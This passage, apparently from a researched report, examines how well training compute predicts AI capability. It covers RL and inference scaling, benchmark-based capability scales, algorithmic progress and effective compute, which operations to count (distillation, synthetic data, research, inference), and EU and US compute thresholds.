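For example, suppose a model's success rate starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 5,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours raises the success rate from 45% to 57%. The next tenfold increase adds only about 2 points.

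The ceiling depended on the recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. This improvement can't be expressed as a multiplier on compute, because no amount of compute would take the first recipe to 61%. The effect depended on the rest of the recipe, and undoing the change in the final recipe made little difference to the same model.

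Some choices slowed the model's early progress but raised its performance ceiling, such as allowing it to write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. When training started from a larger mixture-of-experts model, that model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Khatri and colleagues tested their models mainly on problems like those used in training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested theirs on other subjects. They gave two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, the same kind of training on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

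In mathematics, the effect of reinforcement learning depended on how many attempts the model was allowed. It usually raised success on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

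### Does a FLOP buy the same gain in each phase?

We can't answer this question from these curves, because pretraining studies measure loss against FLOP and the reinforcement learning studies above measure success rates against GPU-hours. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* is a better test because it measures the compute for both phases in FLOP and judges them by the same results.

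The study used chess because small models can learn it and a computer can check every move. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

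When the compute budget was small, pretraining raised first-attempt success more than reinforcement learning did, because reinforcement learning did little for a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters.

More pretraining also made reinforcement learning compute more effective. Over the range studied, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a roughly constant number of percentage points, and that number was larger for models pretrained on more games.

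When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, however, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger ones, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning had made some good moves much more likely, but it had also raised the probability of some bad moves that the models already tended to make.

So an extra FLOP doesn't always produce the same gain in each phase. It does when the budget is divided in the best way, since otherwise moving some compute between phases would help. But the best division depends on the size of the budget and the number of attempts, so no fixed ratio converts compute in one phase into an equivalent amount in another. The researchers found a similar link between pretraining and later gains in a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters, although they tested only that size.

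### Computation spent on answers

One way to use more computation at inference is to try a problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. At 90%, the first attempt usually succeeds and the others add little. At 0%, extra attempts are useless. How much a FLOP at inference helps therefore depends on the success rate the model has already reached through training. This may partly explain why extra tokens helped frontier models much more on FrontierMath than on HealthBench.

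In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) combined training and repeated attempts in one law. To the formula for loss they added a term that falls as a power of k, the number of attempts, and they fitted the new formula to 106 small models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. A smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute, so they expected the best model to be smaller, and trained on much more text, than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule suggests.

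They then compared models trained with the same compute, 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, and gave each the same amount of compute to answer with. On a set of simple reasoning questions, the best model from the usual range had 901 million parameters, could make about one attempt, and scored 18.4%. A model with 37 million parameters could make about 27 attempts and scored 57.9%. The smaller models scored higher on all eight tasks, though on some tasks both scores were below 2%.

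The models therefore had the same training and inference totals, yet one scored three times as high as the other. However, a question counts as solved if any attempt is correct. Someone who can't tell which of the 27 answers is right would benefit much less.

### How far the curves can be extended

Forecasts have worked well when extended only a little beyond the fitted data. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. Cheng and colleagues extended their runs to nearly twice the compute used for fitting, and their forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

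Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two were almost indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. When training continued, the model that practised only mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one that also practised coding levelled off. A short run may therefore reveal little about whether performance will level off later.

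Advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data has held up when extrapolated further. Gopher's budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets Hoffmann and colleagues studied, and the division they recommended still produced a better model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* confirms that the advice holds under various changes to the analysis. But Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large models to compare, and all their fitted runs used less than one full pass through the text, so their law doesn't cover repeated data.

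Forecasting the loss itself is much less certain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) re-examined four published sets of scaling experiments. For each set, they looked for other versions of the formula that fitted the data at least as well as the one found by the standard procedure, then extrapolated these to 300 times the largest compute in the experiments.

The versions' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of the difference arose because the standard procedure hadn't found the best fit. But in a test with artificial data, the estimates from two versions that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. If one version's estimate for a planned model were 10^26 FLOP, the other's would be 7.5 × 10^27.

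## How well compute predicts capability across models

Scaling experiments keep the method fixed, but companies change their methods with almost every release. Released models are therefore a harder test of how well training compute alone predicts capability. The test requires a measure of capability that doesn't itself depend on compute.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers too narrow a range. Early language models would all score 0% on FrontierMath, however much they differed, and recent ones get nearly everything right on older tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a single difficulty, related by:

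score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below scores 12%. The slope is shallower for benchmarks that mix easy and hard tasks.

Ho and colleagues then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test. If one took only easy tests and the other only hard ones, the method estimates how much harder the hard tests are from the scores of models that took both kinds. To make these links between tests reliable, they left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

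Like utilities, capabilities on this scale have no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Differences between models' scores are meaningful, but ratios of the scores aren't.

Neither training compute nor release date enters the calculation. Any relationship between capability and compute must therefore come from the scores themselves.

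The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

As a check, Ho and colleagues compared their capability scale with the time horizons measured by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. An increase of 0.55 units on the capability scale corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. But capability scores and time horizons both rise from year to year, so some of this agreement would appear even if they measured different skills.

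A single number can describe a model's capability fairly well, though not in every detail. Epoch AI found that benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, and 0.68 for pairs from different subject areas. Claude models, for example, do better than their overall capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

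Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overstate their models' capability.

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. For non-reasoning models, the rate is 6 points a year.

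### Scores against compute

The simplest test is to plot benchmark scores against training compute. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) does this for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did little better than guessing. Above that, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, scores rose by 17 points per tenfold increase but were more scattered around the trend.

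The scatter is large on GPQA Diamond too, as six models from Epoch AI's data illustrate.

| Model | Version released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 43% |
| GLM-4 | June 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 36% |
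| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

GPT-4 used about 21 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2. Based on the trend line, it should have scored 16 points higher, but it scored 9 points lower. DeepSeek-V2 is the newer model, so better methods could explain the difference. GLM-4 also did worse than DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which used about a ninth of the compute, and age can't explain that result because the two came out in the same month. However, the compute estimate for GLM-4 could be wrong by a factor of ten, so the two may have used roughly equal compute.

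The results are similar for task length. An online analysis, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, found that training compute accounted for 73% of the variation in METR's time horizons, less than release date did. The analysis had no compute figures for several of the strongest models, including o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated compute from other influences in a much larger sample. They collected 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. They then fitted:

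log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score s are ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), so a score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. The release period and the developer together explained about 21%, and the other 47% was specific to each model. Among models from the same developer and period, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match the score of one at the 90th percentile.

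Compute mattered far more at the frontier. The score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, to 85% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, which is more than the whole gain. General progress in methods added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, but the model-specific remainder fell by 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient compared with OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was compared with Meta's.

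Both findings can be true. The frontier models' compute differed by factors of thousands, so other differences mattered little, whereas many of the 809 models used similar amounts. In the same way, age predicts height well among children between 2 and 16 but poorly within a single school class.

The frontier result relies on an uncertain figure that Mertens and colleagues took from a website, which estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. If GPT-4.5 used 4 × 10^26 FLOP, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 under the same formula. Compute would still be the largest influence, as it was when Mertens and colleagues left out all the website's estimates.

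### Better models from less compute

Some of the best-known recent models don't follow the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. Yet GPT-5 scores 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, which is about a year of progress at the frontier.

GPT-5 also did at least as well as Grok 4. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5 an ECI of 150.0 and Grok 4 147.4 (interval 144.6 to 149.9). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million and GPT-4.5 slightly less, so GPT-5 probably used less compute than either.

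The difference is easier to quantify for o3. Epoch AI says o3 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, or at most about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used about eight times that limit. Ho and colleagues give both models a capability of 2.51.

Epoch AI attributes the gains to post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use more reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. A developer spending $2 million on post-training could then get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining as it once got from $200 million.

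This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, this would have required more experiments, time and high-quality training tasks, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. The company instead did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis likewise reports, in *RL environments and RL for science*, that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from the same base model, GPT-4o.

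Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Further growth would then require larger training runs again. OpenAI did return to larger pretraining runs with GPT-5.5 in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

These comparisons count only the compute used in the final training run, so they leave out inference. Reasoning models usually generate far more text before answering than GPT-4.5 did, so some of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 comes from extra inference compute. Grok 4 and o3 are both reasoning models, so inference explains the difference between them less well.

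### Algorithmic progress

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean a fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If reaching a given score takes 10^25 FLOP one year and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP the next, algorithms have improved by a factor of 4.

Ho and colleagues estimated the rate in two steps. They first measured how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, using three families of Llama models from Meta. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by 1, or by 0.39 units for ten times the compute. They then subtracted the effect of compute from the progress of frontier models. What remained was a rise of 0.297 units a year. The compute that would produce the same rise is:

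e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times as much

The estimated contribution of methods depends heavily on how much capability rises with compute. In the Llama 2 family, capability rose by 0.20 units per natural-log unit of compute, which implies that methods contributed a factor of 4 a year. In the Llama 3.1 family, it rose by only 0.12, so methods must have contributed more, and the factor becomes 20. Each family has just four models, and estimates of the factor range from 1 to 50.

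Other researchers have used different evidence. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reviews several estimates. The most widely cited is a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and a different group of co-authors, who analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead tracks the price of running open models that reach a given benchmark score, and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far.

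| Estimate | Evidence | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | Performance of 231 language models | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | 3× | 1.5–6.8× (GPQA Diamond) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores | 3.5× | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined capability scale | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 60× | Not given |

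The figure for Mertens and colleagues converts their total of 7.5 times into an annual rate. Their period effects suggest that progress was uneven, since nearly all of the gain came between the first and second periods and none came between the second and third.

MIRI's estimate is so much higher partly because it measures progress in matching an old result with less compute, which is easier than reaching a new one. Mertens and colleagues also found rapid progress of this kind. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

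The term "algorithmic progress" may also be misleading, because it covers everything except compute. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of it is better training data. An experiment described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared datasets and model designs from 2019 with those from about 2025, and also found that data contributed more. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size are fixed. The cause of the improvement may not matter for judging how capable a model is, but it matters for forecasting, because the supply of better data could run out while researchers kept finding better algorithms.

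### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training old and new designs side by side. They also removed individual improvements from a small transformer, such as newer activation functions and ways of representing word order. Most of these had reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. The improvements also overlapped, so although their individual factors multiplied to 21.7, together they reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time.

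The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated how much compute each change saved at that scale.

| Change | Compute saved |
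|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× |
| Balancing model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues advised | 3.7× |
| All other improvements | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

At 10^16 FLOP, the total improvement might be only about 20-fold. The first two changes depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. However, the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets would turn a small error in either curve into a large one. The total is also well below the 22,000-fold improvement Ho and his co-authors estimated in 2024 for about the same period.

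Scale-dependent gains can make algorithms seem to improve when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a new design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 100 at 10^23. A company adopts it and increases its training compute from 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP over four years. Measured against the old design, the company's algorithms have become ten times better, or about 1.8 times better each year, even though it used the same design throughout. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this as mistaking the growing benefit of one old improvement for a series of new ones.

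Measured efficiency growth can therefore depend on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use more compute each year. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

Tadepalli finds that published rates differ by an order of magnitude, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions could change some of them by nearly as much.

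### Converting to effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since a reference date. Suppose a company trained one model in 2023 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and another in 2026 with 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms improved by a factor of 3 each year, they improved by a factor of 27 over the three years. The newer model then has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms, more than 13 times that of the older one, although its training used half as many operations.

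With a factor of 2 a year, the newer model's effective compute would be 8 × 10^25, and with a factor of 6 it would be 2.2 × 10^27. The estimate of effective compute is therefore much less certain than the original count of operations. If gains depend on scale, the factor should also differ between large and small models.

### The circularity objection

A more basic problem is that researchers infer the improvement in algorithms from capability. Mertens and colleagues convert any effect in their formula into a multiplier on compute:

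multiplier = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

They apply this to each model's remainder as well as to periods and developers. If a model scores 60% when the formula predicts 50%, the difference in log-odds is 0.41, so the model counts as having 3.3 times as much compute. After this adjustment, every model lies exactly on the line, but only because its score was used to calculate its effective compute.

Choosing the multiplier after seeing a model's score is harmless if the purpose is to express efficiency in convenient units. But to support the claim that effective compute explains or predicts capability, someone has to choose the multiplier before seeing the score.

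Such a test is possible with the figures above. The 2024 estimate of 2.7 times a year used models only up to 2023, so it was fixed before the models below came out. Starting from GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Ho and colleagues' average for the Llama families gives:

predicted capability = 1.60 + 0.168 × ln(compute relative to GPT-4 × 2.7^years since GPT-4)

The table's compute figure for GPT-4.5 is assumed to be slightly lower than Grok 4's, in line with Epoch AI's view of GPT-4.5's cost. The figure for o3 is the upper limit.

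| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Years since GPT-4 | Predicted capability | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.3 | 2.52 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 4 × 10^26 | 2.0 | 2.42 | 2.09 |
| o3 | 6 × 10^25 | 2.1 | 2.13 | 2.51 |

The prediction for Grok 4 is almost exact. The other two predictions are off by 0.33 and 0.38 units, or seven to eight months of frontier progress, and they put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, although GPT-4.5 was well behind. Three models are too few to measure the method's accuracy, but they show that a multiplier based only on the date can rank two models from the same company in the wrong order.

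Choosing the multipliers after seeing the scores would remove both errors. But to match their scores, o3 would need algorithms about 75 times better than GPT-4's and GPT-4.5 would need no improvement, even though OpenAI released the two models within about two months of each other.

o3 could be given its own multiplier, on the grounds that it belongs to a new class of models. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* equates the benefit of reasoning to 10 times the training compute on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. Applying that factor raises the prediction for o3 to 2.52, almost exactly right. But researchers could measure the factor only after reasoning models existed, so a 2023 forecast could not have included it.

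## What a compute total should include

Correcting training compute for better algorithms does not settle which operations to count. Epoch AI adds pretraining and post-training FLOP with equal weight and excludes supporting work such as generating synthetic data.

In a 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that this kind of sum is becoming a worse proxy for capability, for three reasons. A FLOP produces more capability at some stages of training than at others. Developers also use compute in ways that the sum omits, such as training a large model to teach a smaller one. Finally, a released model's capability depends partly on the tools and computation available when people use it.

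Adding an item to the total makes it a better proxy for capability only if a higher total becomes a more reliable sign of a more capable model. If research took up nine-tenths of every company's compute, for example, counting it would multiply every total by ten and leave the comparisons between models unchanged.

### Post-training and synthetic data

Post-training has traditionally been a small part of total training compute, but it can improve performance substantially. According to the Epoch AI and Google DeepMind paper, OpenAI's o1 is probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5, though some of the gain came from giving o1 more time to reason before it answered.

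A compute total should include post-training, but in this case that explains little of the 29-point gain on GPQA Diamond. Post-training increases the total by 10%, which is only 0.04 orders of magnitude. Among released models, scores on the benchmark rise by 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the trend predicts a gain of half a point from 10% more.

Giving post-training a higher weight would fix this example, but no single weight would work everywhere. In the chess experiments, the value of reinforcement learning depended on how much pretraining a model had. But leaving post-training out could become a much larger error, because in 2025 compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months.

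Synthetic data is a smaller part of the total for most models. For phi-4, a Microsoft model that relies heavily on it, generating the data took about 25% of the pretraining budget. But the share can be much larger if a developer generates much more text than it keeps. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten should count the computation for all 100.

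If a model with 500 billion active parameters writes the training text, each token takes about 10^12 FLOP, so a trillion tokens take 10^24. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the text, a trillion usable tokens take 10^25 FLOP, which reaches the EU threshold before the new model's own training begins. Keeping the best tenth should improve the data, which is a reason to count the discarded text. But a developer that kept a random tenth would have the same total without improving the data.

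The guidelines exempt synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. The same text can therefore count toward one model's total but not another's. The guidelines also exempt the training of reward models, the separate networks that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. This exemption is harder to justify, because the quality of the scoring directly affects what the main model learns.

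### A teacher's training

Rules for counting compute differ most on distilled models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3% of the training compute. If we count only each model's own training run, DistilBERT's total is 1.5 orders of magnitude below that of a model it nearly matches.

Suppose a teacher model took 10^26 FLOP to train, and a student takes 10^24. The developer distils ten students from this teacher, so one rule would add a tenth of the teacher's training compute to each student's total. The table also includes a tiny student, and a model the same size as the main student that had the same amount of training without a teacher.

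| Model | Own run only (FLOP) | Own run plus teacher (FLOP) | Own run plus a tenth of the teacher (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Student | 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Tiny student | 10^21 | 1.00 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Untaught model of the student's size | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |

If the total counts only a model's own training run, the distilled student gets the same total as the model trained without a teacher, although distillation is meant to make it the better model. Adding all of the teacher's training compute puts the student slightly above its teacher. It also puts the tiny student almost level with both, even if it can do little more than complete sentences on a phone.

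If a student is charged only a share of its teacher's compute, its total depends on how many other students there are. With 11 students, each one the size of the main student has a total of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer makes a twelfth, the total for each falls to 9.3 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, although none of the existing models has changed. Basing the share on how much the student learned from its teacher would avoid this, but it would require testing the student, which would make the total circular in the same way as effective compute.

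Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend counting all upstream compute, including that of teacher models, partly to make thresholds harder to game. This makes sense for a regulator, because overestimating a tiny student model's compute leads to an unnecessary check, while underestimating a strong one's could let it escape scrutiny. The Commission's final guidelines nevertheless exclude the teacher's training, which an earlier draft had included. They still count the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data.

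For estimating capability, it seems better to report the compute used to train the student separately from the compute used to train the teacher. The teacher may have had a teacher too, so anyone counting compute has to choose where to stop. The same choice arises when deciding whether to include evolution's search in the total for a brain.

### Research runs

Before a final training run, developers run experiments at smaller scales, test ideas that fail and train models they never release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. The final runs of the models it released, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million.

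Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares this with the spending that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public in January 2026.

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | R&D total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
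| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated spending on final runs comes from one video model. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%. The figures are also in dollars. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so research probably accounts for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

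Counting all research compute would therefore raise the totals by up to about one order of magnitude. It would change the ratio between OpenAI's and MiniMax's totals by a factor of only 2.4, which is small compared with the errors in many compute estimates. It would also require a rule for dividing research compute among models, since one experiment may improve several models, including future ones.

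A more serious problem is that the results of research spread. Epoch AI points out that companies behind the frontier can skip much of the experimentation by learning what works from publications, rumours or other companies' models. Suppose one company uses 10^27 FLOP to discover a recipe, another reads about it, and both then use it in identical training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The models would be equally capable, but a total that included research would be 11 times higher for the discoverer's model. The Commission excludes research whose only contribution is what people learn from it. This rule is better for measuring capability, although a historian of AI who wanted to know how much search went into finding the recipe would need to count the research.

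### Inference

The computation used to serve customers is even less suitable for a model's total. Suppose a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, has 100 billion active parameters and processes 10 trillion tokens a day. Serving it takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so use alone would double its total in 50 days, though the model would be no more capable than at release.

Inference is now a large part of developers' budgets. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on it in 2024, between three and four times as much as on final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds what is known about how they divided that capacity.

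| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Division in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | About half for research and training, half for inference |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Weak evidence of about 1 million for research and training |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Most spending went to research and training |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | No estimate |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | No estimate |

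Of these companies, only OpenAI has a reasonably clear breakdown of its compute use. About $8 billion of its $16.3 billion in compute spending went to research and training, which corresponds to roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips ran for a year at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would perform about 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 30 times the estimate for Grok 4's training. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain, because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between frontier AI and products such as advertising.

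Even the inference total depends on whose computers it includes. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting this usage would raise OpenAI's compute by around 25%.

The amount of inference compute used per answer does affect what a model can do. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a training threshold could become as powerful as one above it by using more compute to answer. This has limits, since a model at the level of GPT-4 might make poor use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. But including inference in a threshold would make the result depend partly on how people use the model, which a developer can't know in advance, especially if anyone can download it. Reporting capability at several inference budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues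 recommend, avoids the need to add training and inference compute together.

### Human effort

FLOP counts omit the work of the people who wrote the training data. One could try to convert that work into operations, using Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for a brain. If each token took one second to write, the 17 trillion tokens in a training run of 10^26 FLOP would represent about 540,000 years of writing. That would be 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or 170 times the compute used in the training run.

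Including the computation that went into writing the training text would make the compute total a worse proxy for machine intelligence. Most developers train on much of the same public text, so this would add an enormous and nearly identical number to each model's total, hiding the differences between models.

Data that a developer commissions is more informative, because competitors may not have it. Suppose a company pays experts $100 an hour to write 100,000 worked solutions that take an hour each. At the same conversion rate, their work amounts to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, only 0.4% of a 10^26 FLOP run, though the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. The cost, $10 million, is much easier to establish. Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because human data costs money but uses no compute.

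### Thresholds in law

Laws that rely on compute have to settle these questions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

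The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Companies that modify someone else's model become responsible as its provider only if they use more than a third of its original training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1%. Even reasoning training on the scale of o1's, which contributed to a 29-point gain on GPQA Diamond, would use well under a third.

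President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the government has rescinded, also used 10^26. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, uses the same number and counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.

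### The dispute over thresholds

The main argument for compute thresholds is that compute is easy to estimate in advance, easy to audit and comparable between companies. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but they defend it as one tool among many that can help identify the models that deserve closer examination.

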